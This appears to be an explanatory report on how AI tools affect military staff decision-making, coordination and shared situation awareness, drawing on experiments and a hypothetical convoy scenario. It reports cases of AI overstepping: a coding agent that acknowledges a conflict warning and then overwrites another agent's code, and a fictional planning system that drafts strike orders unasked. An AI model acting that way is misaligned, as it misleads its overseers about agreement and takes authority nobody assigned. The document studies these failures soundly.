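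The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team anchored on it, so this first proposal shaped their later thinking. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that they did not have the resources for the plan. One member still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

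They call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from one team, with no comparison team that started from a human's plan, and people also anchor on each other's first ideas. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the episode is a poor guide to how often current tools overlook resource limits. The member's deference is more relevant because it came after the group had found the flaw. A better model would make such flaws rarer, but it would also give that member more reason to defer again. Still, the group found the error, which a lone officer with the same attitude might have missed.

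### Does an assigned dissenter help?

One traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, a member the group assigns to argue against the favoured option. Assigned advocates often have no real disagreement to express, they risk being shunned for challenging powerful colleagues, and they cannot voice objections that other members keep to themselves (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*).

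Software can take over the role of challenging a group's conclusions, which staff officers may avoid for fear of contradicting a superior. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model did this with groups predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under some conditions.

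Lee and colleagues tested the approach in groups with unequal power. They divided 96 people into 24 groups and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote in a text chat. In one condition, after every eight messages, an AI posted questions that challenged the majority. In the other, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

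The AI's own challenges improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. Passing juniors' objections through the AI increased participation but left juniors feeling less safe and less satisfied. The study was designed to measure safety, engagement, satisfaction and workload, so it cannot show whether either method led to better decisions. Playing a junior for an afternoon is also a weak substitute for military rank.

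Rewording an objection can also hide the evidence behind it from the rest of the staff. The sergeant's warning about the bridge is persuasive because an engineer saw the crack that afternoon. If the AI posts the warning as a general question about the bridge, the other officers lose their best reason to take it seriously.

Neither experiment shows whether discussion corrects an AI's errors or spreads them, which is the more basic question. To test this, researchers would need to give groups both right and wrong advice and record each member's answer before and after the discussion. Direct tests seem scarce, and none of the experiments described here tested a staff this way.

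### A second model as reviewer

A headquarters could also ask a second AI to check the first. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest to testing this, although it studied individuals. In the study, 260 people each answered 50 yes-or-no prediction questions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Every adviser was right 70% of the time.

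Three advisers led to better final answers than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers were no better than three. The table shows how often people changed their first answer when most of a three-adviser panel disagreed with it.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
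| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | One dissent | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | One dissent | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | One dissent | 37% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the published rate at which people kept a right first answer. A single dissenting adviser kept people from giving up many right answers, and on the income task it roughly halved the rate at which they did so. But it also made people reject right advice more often. The two rates are close in every row, so people could barely tell right advice from wrong with or without a dissenter. The dissent made them more cautious in general, which is useful mainly where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

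The advisers in this experiment were decision trees, simple programs that Tsuchiya and Baba trained on samples of the same 500 cases. GPT-4o only wrote their explanations, so the results don't show how much two language models' errors overlap. Some overlap seems likely, because developers train such models on much of the same text and a staff would probably give both the same documents. A second model given only the three-day-old bridge record can't find the crack, but an older model with access to the message log might.

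An AI reviewer can share its users' omissions too. In another War College exercise in July 2025, students wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor the AI tool Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that Donovan missed it because generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so nothing prompted the tool to raise it.

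A headquarters can measure how much two models' misses overlap before it relies on the second model. It could give both models the same 100 recommendations with known errors. If each model misses 30 of the errors and their misses are independent, both would miss about nine of the same errors. If both miss 25 of the same errors, the correlation between their misses is about 0.76, and the second model catches only five of the 30 errors that the first one missed.

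### Judging separately and breaking ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, decides between them. The procedure was simulated with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. Overall, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice and then decided.

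The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.89 points worse than ordinary advice. People whose own answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them, but a fresh tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently harder for people too, so people erred on the same cases even though they had never seen the AI's output.

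The procedure did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Based on the published averages, it would stop being worthwhile if a mistake made when the AI is wrong did more than about three times as much harm as one made when the AI is right. Getting stuck at a broken bridge could easily harm a convoy more than three times as much as a two-hour detour.

The procedure also depends on disagreement to trigger a closer look. If the logistics officer and the system both rely on the old bridge record, they will agree, and the tiebreaker will never see the case.

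## How does a staff keep a shared picture when software assembles it?

By eight in the evening, all four cells in the convoy headquarters share a common operational picture of the river road, but it is wrong about the bridge. Software plotted the bridge from a three-day-old record, and the officers received the finished map. This saves a staff hours of work, but officers used to learn how much they did not know by doing some of that work.

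### What officers learn by drawing the map

In *Ergonomic Challenges for Digitization*, Stanton, Walker and colleagues (2010) watched the headquarters of a British battle group, a force of several companies, plan by hand during an exercise in Germany. The staff had two hours to plan an attack on enemy troops who had parachuted into the battle group's area, or about 17 minutes for each of the seven questions in the British Army's planning method. The officers used paper maps, transparent overlays, whiteboards and flip charts, most of which everyone in the planning area could see.

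The chief of staff and the commander went through their orders line by line, wrote the tasks on a whiteboard and listed what they still needed to know. The staff radioed these questions to the brigade above and tracked the replies on the whiteboard, so unanswered questions stayed in view. Later, an engineer copied the areas to watch, the target areas and the decision points from a map overlay into a hand-drawn table that gave each one a purpose and a unit. Stanton and colleagues argue that drawing up the table checked the plan's logic. For example, an area with no unit to watch it would leave a blank.

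People who build a picture also have to handle its sources. An officer plotting the bridge by hand would look up the record and probably notice its date. If she also had the patrol's report, she would have to choose between them and would remember rejecting one. The finished map shows only the chosen version. A bridge that three patrols confirmed this morning can look exactly like one from an old database. This adds to the out-of-the-loop problem, because an officer who sees only the finished map also can't tell where the reasoning was weak.

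The study followed one headquarters and had no digital one for comparison, so it cannot show how many errors planning by hand prevents. *Decisions, decisions….and even more decisions* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2009) examined a digital planning system in a three-week British Army field trial with a full division, brigade and battle group. It found that flaws in the system made decisions harder, slower and more prone to error. To add one weather symbol, an officer had to find the area, click a button, click the map, hold down a key while right-clicking an icon, and check the screen. The brigade kept a paper map alongside the digital one during the battle, and as many as six people at a time gathered around the paper map to work out what was happening.

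The trial is evidence against clumsy software, but it provides little evidence about tools that work well. Staff don't learn about the enemy by right-clicking icons, so a program could take over that work without reducing their awareness. Awareness suffers when software also takes over judgments, such as which of two conflicting reports to believe. A headquarters could let software plot everything its sources agree on and leave the conflicts to an officer. In the convoy headquarters, this would work only if the software could read the message log, because it would find no conflict without it.

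### One symbol, several meanings

Officers can draw different conclusions from the same correct map. If a bridge symbol turns amber, the logistics officer may think trucks can cross one at a time, while the plans officer thinks the convoy needs another road. The engineer who changed the colour may have meant only that he wanted to inspect the bridge again. The officers see little reason to compare interpretations because they all see the same symbol.

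In an example from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a storm means changed flight patterns and delays to an air operations officer, while to an army officer it affects troop positions and supply vehicles. The report recommends tailoring displays to each role, with filters that let an officer see what people in other roles are looking at and what they have concluded from it. Conclusions are easier to challenge than symbols. If the logistics display read "bridge will carry loaded fuel trucks", the sergeant who had read the patrol's report would have a specific claim to dispute.

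People who sit together can settle what they mean more simply. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues observed crews in a simulator of a Royal Navy frigate's operations room. Crew members sat side by side but watched their own screens and talked mostly over headsets. When something needed clarifying, they pointed at a screen. Cells in separate buildings cannot do that, so they have to say which bridge they mean and what they think its symbol implies.

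### Agreement or delivery

Researchers disagree about what counts as a good picture for a team. In Endsley's theory of shared awareness, team members must agree on what their tasks have in common. In the theory of distributed situation awareness, which Neville Stanton and his co-authors proposed in the frigate paper, the right knowledge must reach the right person or tool at the right time.

The paper illustrates the second theory with a fire crew. A handheld analyser detects toxic gas above a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to leave the building. His commander sees him pause in the doorway, realises that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander never learns the gas level and doesn't need to. Stanton and colleagues call such views different but compatible, and warn that focusing on sharing can direct attention to the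 wrong parts of a task.

This criticism is weaker against Endsley's definition than against the everyday idea of a shared picture. Her definition would not require the commander to know the gas level either, because his job doesn't depend on it. They disagree more deeply about whether a device can hold awareness, which Endsley places in people's minds and Stanton and colleagues attribute to the analyser as well.

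*State-of-Science*, a review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, most of them supporters of the distributed theory, applies that theory to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's three airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand why. A conventional explanation is that the pilot at the controls lost situational awareness. *State-of-Science* argues that the crew and aircraft lost it as a system, beginning when the sensors sent false data to the cockpit. An investigator can trace the data back to the sensors without believing that a sensor is aware of anything.

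In a staff that uses AI, Endsley's theory predicts trouble when cells disagree about something they all need to know, as when the logistics officer changes the route without telling the fires cell. The distributed theory predicts trouble wherever a connection is missing, even if everybody agrees, as when a patrol's report is in a log that the route system doesn't read. Linking the log to the route system might fix that problem, but a larger shared map would not.

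Under Endsley's framework, the missing report would also be a failure of team awareness, so the theories overlap a good deal. A weakness of the distributed theory is that it is easy to judge whether the cells' views were compatible by the result, in this case whether the convoy arrived. To test the theory, researchers have to write down beforehand who needs which fact and by when.

Both theories have some support. The National Academies cite several studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance. Sorensen, in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that distributed awareness correlated strongly with good performance. But skilled teams may be better at agreeing, passing on information and completing the task, so these correlations do not show which theory a headquarters should follow.

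### Knowing who knows

A staff can function with very little shared knowledge if its members know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" in the 1980s for an arrangement in which each person remembers some things and also who knows the rest. A logistics officer doesn't have to understand bridge piers if he knows the engineers do. Stanton and colleagues' frigate paper describes a similar idea, "meta-SA", which is knowledge of what information the other people and tools in a system hold.

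This mental directory has to include the software and what the software leaves out. The logistics officer in the convoy headquarters knows that the route system holds bridge records, but not that it omits patrol reports, so he consults the wrong source. A chat assistant that answers every question in one window could make this worse, because officers may stop learning which cell or database supplied each answer. This is an inference from the theory, and a headquarters could check it by asking each officer who would be first to know if the bridge closed.

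New teams are probably most at risk when software assembles the shared picture. The National Academies note that members of teams formed at short notice often don't understand one another's capabilities and may use different terms, work different shifts and hold different security clearances. Software might help such a team find an expert, provided it names the person who supplied the information.

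### Measuring what a team knows

Endsley's main test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask each person what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They score the answers against the true state of the simulation. To measure shared awareness, they also compare two people's answers to the questions that matter to both jobs. In the convoy headquarters, a freeze at eight o'clock might produce these answers.

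| Question | True answer | Logistics officer | Fires officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which road is in the plan? | River road | River road | River road |
| Can the bridge carry a loaded fuel truck? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May artillery fire on the hill road? | Yes | No | Yes |

The officers agree on two of the three answers, but their shared answer about the bridge is wrong. Scoring agreement alone would count that answer as a success, so experimenters need to score accuracy as well.

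Freezing works in simulations but not in a real operation. It also tests memory, so an officer who cannot recall the crossing time but knows where to find it would lose a mark, even though she could still do her job. Questions about enemy intent may have no true answer to score against.

Supporters of the distributed theory usually study communication. In the frigate study, they recorded radio calls, conversations, gestures and notes, and interviewed an expert about his decisions. They used these to draw a network of the facts each phase of the task required. In the convoy headquarters, such a network would connect the cracked pier to the patrol and the sergeant, but not to anyone choosing the route. Researchers can use this method without interrupting the staff's work, but they may miss what people know and never mention, and a recorded message does not prove that the recipient understood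 it.

The amount of communication is a poor measure by itself. Sorensen found that more effective teams communicated more, and in a different pattern. But in an experiment with 20 drone crews, reported in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), crews that sent more messages tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.34, which could easily be chance with so few crews. Grimm, Demir and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, used entropy, a measure that rises when a team reorganises itself. A high value is ambiguous, because a staff might reorganise after noticing a problem or because it is confused.

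A third method is to create a problem and see whether the team deals with it. Cooke and colleagues call these problems "roadblocks". One example is a new target that appears during a mission. Exercise organisers could close the convoy's bridge at nine o'clock and time how long the staff takes to change the route. This measures whether the staff acted on what it knew, but if nothing happens, it doesn't show where the information stopped. The problem also has to be noticeable. In one of the drone experiments, participants mostly missed deliberate breakdowns in communication because people expect delays in text chat. A headquarters that relies on chat could miss a broken link for the same reason.

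### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Cooke and colleagues used these methods to study what happens when software fills one role in a small command team. Thirty crews flew a simulated reconnaissance drone on five missions of up to 40 minutes each. The navigator planned the route, the pilot flew the drone and the photographer took pictures of targets. They communicated only by text. For each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

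Ten crews had a software pilot, which the researchers called a synthetic teammate. Ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
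| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1–5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

Crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as crews with a novice, with no statistically significant difference in team scores, but the software itself flew worse. It had averaged 889 in 120 earlier test runs with simple simulated partners, well above the human novices, but averaged 608 with real people. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices' did. In four missions it stopped responding, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. A headquarters that tests a planning tool only with scripted users could similarly overestimate it.

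Cooke and colleagues attribute the weak teamwork to communication. They distinguish pushing information (volunteering it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). The human crews in their earlier experiment volunteered more status updates and tended to ask fewer questions as they gained practice. Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the software pilot pulled more than they pushed and did not learn to anticipate one another. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2019 study of the same kind of crew, likewise describes effective communication as anticipating what teammates need.

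The counts support only part of this conclusion. Crews with the software pilot volunteered the fewest updates, and their questions didn't decline with practice. But they asked fewer questions than the other crews, even in the last mission. Across the first and last missions, they averaged about four questions for every ten updates, compared with about six for the other crews. They seem to have communicated less in both directions, although they repeated requests slightly more often. One likely reason is that the software couldn't reliably understand ordinary English, so people had to write to it using a template.

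The expert pilot's crews had the best results. Their odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with software. This suggests that one well-informed member can improve a team by passing on and requesting information at the right moment. However, the expert also flew better and asked scripted questions, so the results do not isolate the effect of volunteering information.

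What people believe about a teammate may matter too. In the earlier experiment, all 20 pilots were human, but the researchers told half of the crews that theirs was software. Those crews liked the pilot more. They also gave more suggestions, 696 to 511, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Team scores were almost the same. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "software" group said they had at some point suspected the pilot was human, but the question may have prompted that answer.

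The synthetic pilot's developers built it on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and attention, rather than on a language model. Language models need no message template, and *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, predicts that they will improve communication and coordination among teams. The language-model studies closest to staff work, the Army War College game and Lee and colleagues' discussion groups, did not measure who knew what. A model that writes fluent English may still respond only when asked. To help the convoy, it would have to alert the logistics officer, unprompted, that a flood had occurred since anyone last inspected the bridge, without burying the warning among dozens of others.

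### Four ways the convoy's picture can fail

Time stamps, source links, assumption logs and spoken briefbacks can each expose a different error in a picture that software has assembled. None of the experiments described here tested these practices in a staff, so the argument for them is based on how they work. Organisers could test them by planting an error in an exercise and comparing staffs that use a practice with staffs that don't. If 40% of staffs found the error without the practice and 70% found it with the practice, organisers would need about 40 staffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few armies could spare that many.

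Suppose the map refreshes every minute, and the symbol for a bridge reads "updated 19:59" although the record behind it is three days old. Showing the time of the last observation beside the symbol would reveal the record's age, but officers may ignore that time if half the symbols on the map are based on equally old records.

Connecting the system to the message log would create a new risk that its summaries leave out important caveats. The patrol might have written that the bridge is open to light vehicles but that a pier is cracked and fuel trucks should stay off it. An AI summary for the evening briefing could shorten this to "river bridge open". Van Rijn and colleagues write that a staff has to condense data for its superiors "without excluding relevant facts", but which facts are relevant depends on who is reading. The caveat is vital for a fuel convoy but irrelevant for a scout car.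 A link from the summary to the patrol's message would expose the omission if somebody opened it. An officer who opens one link in ten at random would probably miss this one, so the staff should at least open the links behind any fact the order depends on.

Cells can also get different answers because they ask slightly different questions. Suppose the logistics cell asks a chat assistant for the fastest route that gets forty trucks to the brigade by six, and is given the river road. The plans cell asks for the most dependable route and is given the hill road. Both answers may be reasonable, and each cell may assume that the other received the same one. Even identical prompts can produce different answers, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. With an assumption log, a shared list of the question, data and priorities behind each answer the staff uses, the staff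 could see that one cell asked for speed and the other for dependability, and that the commander has not chosen between them. The log works only if both cells fill it in before they act, which is more likely if an entry takes one line.

At a midnight shift change, the outgoing logistics officer tells his replacement that the convoy will leave at two and take the river road. He has doubts about the bridge and is waiting for the engineers to call, but the system's output includes neither fact, and he is tired and doesn't mention either. She takes over the plan without knowing the reasons for or against the route, when there is little time left to switch to the hill road. In a spoken briefback, she would explain in her own words why the staff chose the river road, what the choice depends on and what would change it. If she couldn't say why the bridge was safe, he would have a reason to mention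 the call. She would still need to call the engineers herself, because he can only tell her what he knows.

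## How does AI affect coordination between staff cells and commands?

Staff cells that agree about the state of a bridge still have to settle who uses which road, when and on whose authority. Recommendation systems can help by giving every cell the same data, but they can also give each cell advice that is good for its own job but interferes with another cell's work. In one laboratory experiment, teams did worse for a short time after a skilled AI player replaced one of their members. The US Army has spent about a year exercising with a command system meant to connect its cells, but the Army's public accounts are mostly about faster data and faster strikes.

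### How staffs coordinate now

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. It lets people adapt when the plan fails. If a convoy officer knows only that his trucks must arrive by six, he has to ask what to do when he can't meet that deadline. If he also knows that the brigade needs the fuel to attack at noon, he can see that arriving at eight is still acceptable.

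Liaison officers work in another unit's headquarters, where they speak for their own commander and explain what the messages leave out. In synchronisation meetings, the cells review the coming hours together to find where their plans conflict or depend on one another. Decision rights determine who may approve, change or veto something. In the convoy headquarters, the logistics officer might decide the order of the trucks, while only the operations officer can assign a road.

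A synchronisation meeting works only if plans stay unchanged long enough for people to compare them. Suppose each of the four cells revises its plan every two hours between six o'clock and midnight, and someone compares each revision with the other three plans. That makes 36 comparisons. If software lets each cell revise its plan every ten minutes, there are 432. Software could do many of these comparisons, such as checking whether two units will be in the same place, but somebody still has to decide which unit should move.

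### Two good plans for one road

Suppose the headquarters has learned about the cracked pier by ten o'clock. The logistics cell's tool now proposes sending the trucks down the hill road at midnight. The fires cell's separate tool proposes moving a gun battery at 1 a.m. along the same road in the opposite direction. Each proposal is a good answer to the question its cell asked, but part of the road has only one lane, and loaded tankers can't easily reverse. The table gives illustrative delays.

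| Trucks | Guns | Delay to trucks | Delay to guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road at midnight | Hill road at one | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Hill road at midnight | Hill road once the trucks have passed | None | 2 hours |
| Hill road once the guns have passed | Hill road at one | 2 hours | None |
| Hill road at midnight | Farm track | None | 40 minutes |

The farm track can take tracked guns but not fuel trucks. Sending the guns that way is the best joint solution if an hour's delay does about equal harm to either unit. The fires tool ranked this route second because it is slower and the tool had no information about the trucks. If the staff sees only each tool's first choice, it may spend its time arguing about who should wait. Holding the trucks would be better if an hour's delay to the guns did more than three times as much harm as an hour's delay to the trucks. Neither tool can make this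 comparison without the commander's priorities as an input.

A shared booking system would prevent the collision but could still give a poor result. If logistics booked the hill road first, the fires tool would switch to the farm track, causing a 40-minute delay. If fires booked first, the trucks would have no other road and would be delayed by two hours. The cell with the faster software would usually get the road, whatever the commander wanted. The staff would do better to have each tool list its second choice and the delay it would cause, so that the operations officer can compare them.

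Letting the tools negotiate with each other may not solve coordination problems either. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes two AI agents writing parts of the same program. One warned that a change the other planned would conflict with its own work. The second agent acknowledged the concern, but overwrote the first agent's code anyway and delivered an incompatible design. The researcher had expected models that communicate in English to coordinate more closely, but found that their fluency often masked failures. Planning a convoy is different from writing software, but a staff reading such an exchange could easily mistake acknowledgement for agreement.

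### One fast cell

Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, argues in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that AI could help a force keep a faster tempo than its enemy, but he warns against overreliance on numbers. He puts great weight on acting effectively before the enemy does. That advantage depends on how fast the whole headquarters works, so speeding up one cell may barely change it.

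Suppose the fires cell proposes four fire missions an hour by hand and 24 with software, and the officer who approves them needs ten minutes for each. She can approve six an hour, so the queue grows by 18 an hour. After three hours, 54 missions are waiting, and a new one will wait nine hours, by which time the target has probably moved. To keep up with the software, she would have to cut her checking time to two and a half minutes per mission, although nobody decided that the missions needed less checking.

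Supply can fall behind too. Even at six missions an hour, the guns would use 50% more ammunition than the logistics cell planned for when the rate was four. The logistics cell would find out only when the gun crews asked for more shells, unless the fires cell warned it beforehand.

A headquarters can limit the fast cell's output to what the others can handle, or set the software to send only its most urgent proposals. It can also change who has authority to decide, for example by letting a junior officer approve missions far from civilians and friendly troops. That speeds up approval, and because the change is made openly, the commander can judge whether the extra risk is acceptable.

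### Authority that nobody assigned

Wilcox and Metcalf open their article on AI and command with a fictional crisis in which a planning system drafts strike orders, allocates air defences and fills in a notification to NATO without a request. A second system then starts a 60-second countdown. The officer on duty can still refuse, but refusing means undoing work and explaining why. The scene resembles the real War College game in which a student deferred to a tool's plan after the team had found the flaw in it.

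A recommendation can also gain authority before anyone approves it. Staffs often tell units to start preparing before a plan is final, because preparation takes time. If software proposes a river road and copies that route into the early notice, the transport company will brief its drivers on it and send guides to the crossing. By then, changing the route would take an hour of work, and the operations officer may accept the river road for that reason alone. The officer, not the system, has the authority to assign a road, but makes the decision only after most of the alternatives have become harder to adopt.

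Marking every entry on the map as proposed or approved, with the name of the approving officer, would make it easier to notice which entries have not been approved. The software should also keep proposed entries out of orders and away from other tools, since a program that reads the map may treat a proposed route as approved.

### What makes automation a team player?

Researchers asked what software would need to coordinate with people long before language models existed. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) sets out four requirements for people who work together. They must agree to cooperate, be predictable to one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The paper argues from earlier research and observation, and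 does not test whether teams that meet the requirements perform better.

The agreement to cooperate, which the paper calls a Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. Each member agrees to put shared goals ahead of short-term ones, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into such a compact. Current tools converse much better, but they can acknowledge a problem without acting on it, as the coding agents did. They can also still fail without warning, as when the software pilot in the drone experiments stopped responding during four missions.

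Skilled teams become predictable through long experience together. Organisations with high turnover have to rely on written procedures instead, and so do most military staffs, whose officers change posts every few years. A route planner with fixed rules fits such procedures fairly well. A language model is harder to predict because its answers vary and an update can suddenly change its behaviour. Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that making software more adaptable can make it less predictable.

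Current tools are best at responding to redirection. An officer can tell a chat assistant in plain English to avoid any bridge not inspected since the flood, and can see immediately whether the route changes. But the instruction usually reaches only the tool in that officer's cell, so the fires cell's tool may still include the bridge in its recommendations.

Common ground remains difficult to maintain, partly because a display can't show what people have noticed. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander wasn't sure that one of his staff had seen it, so he phoned to check. A modern system could record that the officer had opened the entry, but the officer also learned from the call that the event mattered to the commander.

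A headquarters choosing software could check whether people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and whether they can easily redirect it (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002, *How to make automated systems team players*). Staff officers could test both in an afternoon. A tool that passes might still leave two cells with conflicting plans, because the test covers only one tool and its users.

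### An AI player replaces a teammate

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested what happens when an automated agent joins a team that already works well together. Participants played a Nintendo game in which they had one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Bruce Kogut, describes the design. People first played four rounds alone, which measured their skill, and then formed 110 two-person teams. Two teams at a time made up a "firm" that shared a screen and had to avoid getting in each other's way. The teams played 12 rounds, and after the sixth the game's own AI replaced one member of some teams.

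In solo rounds, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients on average, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people outperformed it. Yet in the first round after the change, teams in which an AI had replaced a member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, the teams with an AI collected about three fewer ingredients each, or roughly 4% less.

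The coordination problem probably persisted into the last round, even though the mixed teams were by then scoring as well as the human teams. If solo scores simply added up, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients and a person with the AI would collect 13.9, about 9% more. The mixed teams were therefore still not getting the benefit of the AI's better play. This calculation is rough because players who share a screen can obstruct one another.

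Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* found that people with an AI teammate became worse at anticipating others' movements and bumped into them more often. They also reported less trust and put in less effort. Performance fell most in low- and medium-skilled teams. Highly skilled teams performed slightly better than before, and Kogut advises firms to introduce AI to their most skilled workers first.

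The most relevant finding for a staff may be that all-human teams sharing a firm with a mixed team also did worse in the first round after the change. Their losses contributed as much to the firm's decline as the mixed team's did. A headquarters that gives a tool to the fires cell and measures only that cell could miss a similar loss in logistics.

Any newcomer might disrupt a team. *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) included a group in which another person would replace the missing player, a comparison needed to separate the effect of an AI from that of any newcomer. In the interview, Kogut said that the disruption spread to neighbouring teams only when the newcomer was an AI, but he gave no figures for teams that received a new person.

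The loss lasted about five minutes of play, and nobody can convert that into days of staff work. The AI player also acted for itself, while a recommendation system leaves the action to a person. A staff could still use the design by recording how neighbouring cells perform before and after one cell gets a tool, over enough repetitions to see whether the loss fades.

### Smaller staffs and mission command

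Some researchers think AI calls for a different kind of staff. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer argued in a 2025 piece for the Washington think tank CSIS that staff structures inherited from Napoleon's time may no longer be valid. AI agents, which carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, would do much of the work that large cells do now.

Smaller headquarters are easier to hide and move, which matters because in Ukraine even faint radio signals have exposed units to attack within minutes (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Fewer people also means fewer handovers at which information can get lost, and one officer with good software might cover several functions. Some evidence for this comes from a randomised trial with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, described in One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic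 Teammate*, a co-author's account. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, in the paper *The Cybernetic Teammate*, found that professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. If an officer trained in logistics could draft a plan that also made sense to the fires cell, the headquarters would need fewer meetings to reconcile the two cells' plans. However, the trial didn't test how people using AI perform against an enemy who is trying to mislead them.

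Wilcox and Metcalf argue that replacing staff with agents would erode mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a purpose and the freedom to decide how to achieve it. US Army doctrine bases it on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Suppose a company commander finds an undefended hill that is worth more than her original objective, but needs a neighbouring unit's engineers to hold it. Whoever decides whether the hill justifies moving the engineers has to know why they were with that unit and how tired both units are. Officers who only approved an agent's plan may not know this because of the out-of-the-loop problem.

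Wilcox and Metcalf also object on technical grounds. Experiments with staff officers at US Army North showed that language models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. An agent that chains together tasks requiring these abilities would compound the errors. This objection becomes outdated quickly, and they concede that the technology has already advanced, but their point about understanding does not depend on how good the models are. They suggest that officers think about a problem before giving it to an AI, and stop using the tool whenever it starts to weaken their understanding of the plan.

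Software could also support mission command. A company commander who has lost contact with headquarters might use a tool on her own vehicle to work out how to carry out her commander's intent. But the network that normally links her to headquarters could also let a general watch her company in real time and direct it himself. Which of these happens depends largely on whether commanders leave decision rights where they are.

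How far a staff can shrink depends partly on how much checking the software needs. Suppose 30 officers work each shift and software does half of their work. If checking the software takes a quarter of the time it saves, the headquarters needs about 19 people per shift, not 15. When the network fails, those 19 must do the work of 30, and some of them may never have done it by hand. An army could run small AI-assisted staffs beside full-sized ones in exercises, cut the network halfway through and see which subordinate units still act in line with the commander's intent. It would be wise to do this before cutting posts, since experienced staff officers take years to replace.

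### What the US Army's exercises have shown

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the US Army's attempt to replace systems that each handle one function, such as fires, logistics or airspace. Its four layers are infrastructure (such as servers), transport (the communications links), data and applications. The shared data layer could help with the road conflict because it would let the logistics and fires tools read each other's plans.

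The Army began expanding the prototype in September 2025. Anduril, a defence technology company, led the version for the 4th Infantry Division, which used it in the Ivy Sting and Ivy Mass exercises. Lockheed Martin led a separate version for the 25th Infantry Division. The company demonstrated its version at Lightning Surge 1 in Hawaii and claims that it updates information across applications in real time and lets soldiers report by voice or chat (Taylor, 2026, *Command and control prototype demonstrated during U.S. Army exercise by Lockheed Martin*).

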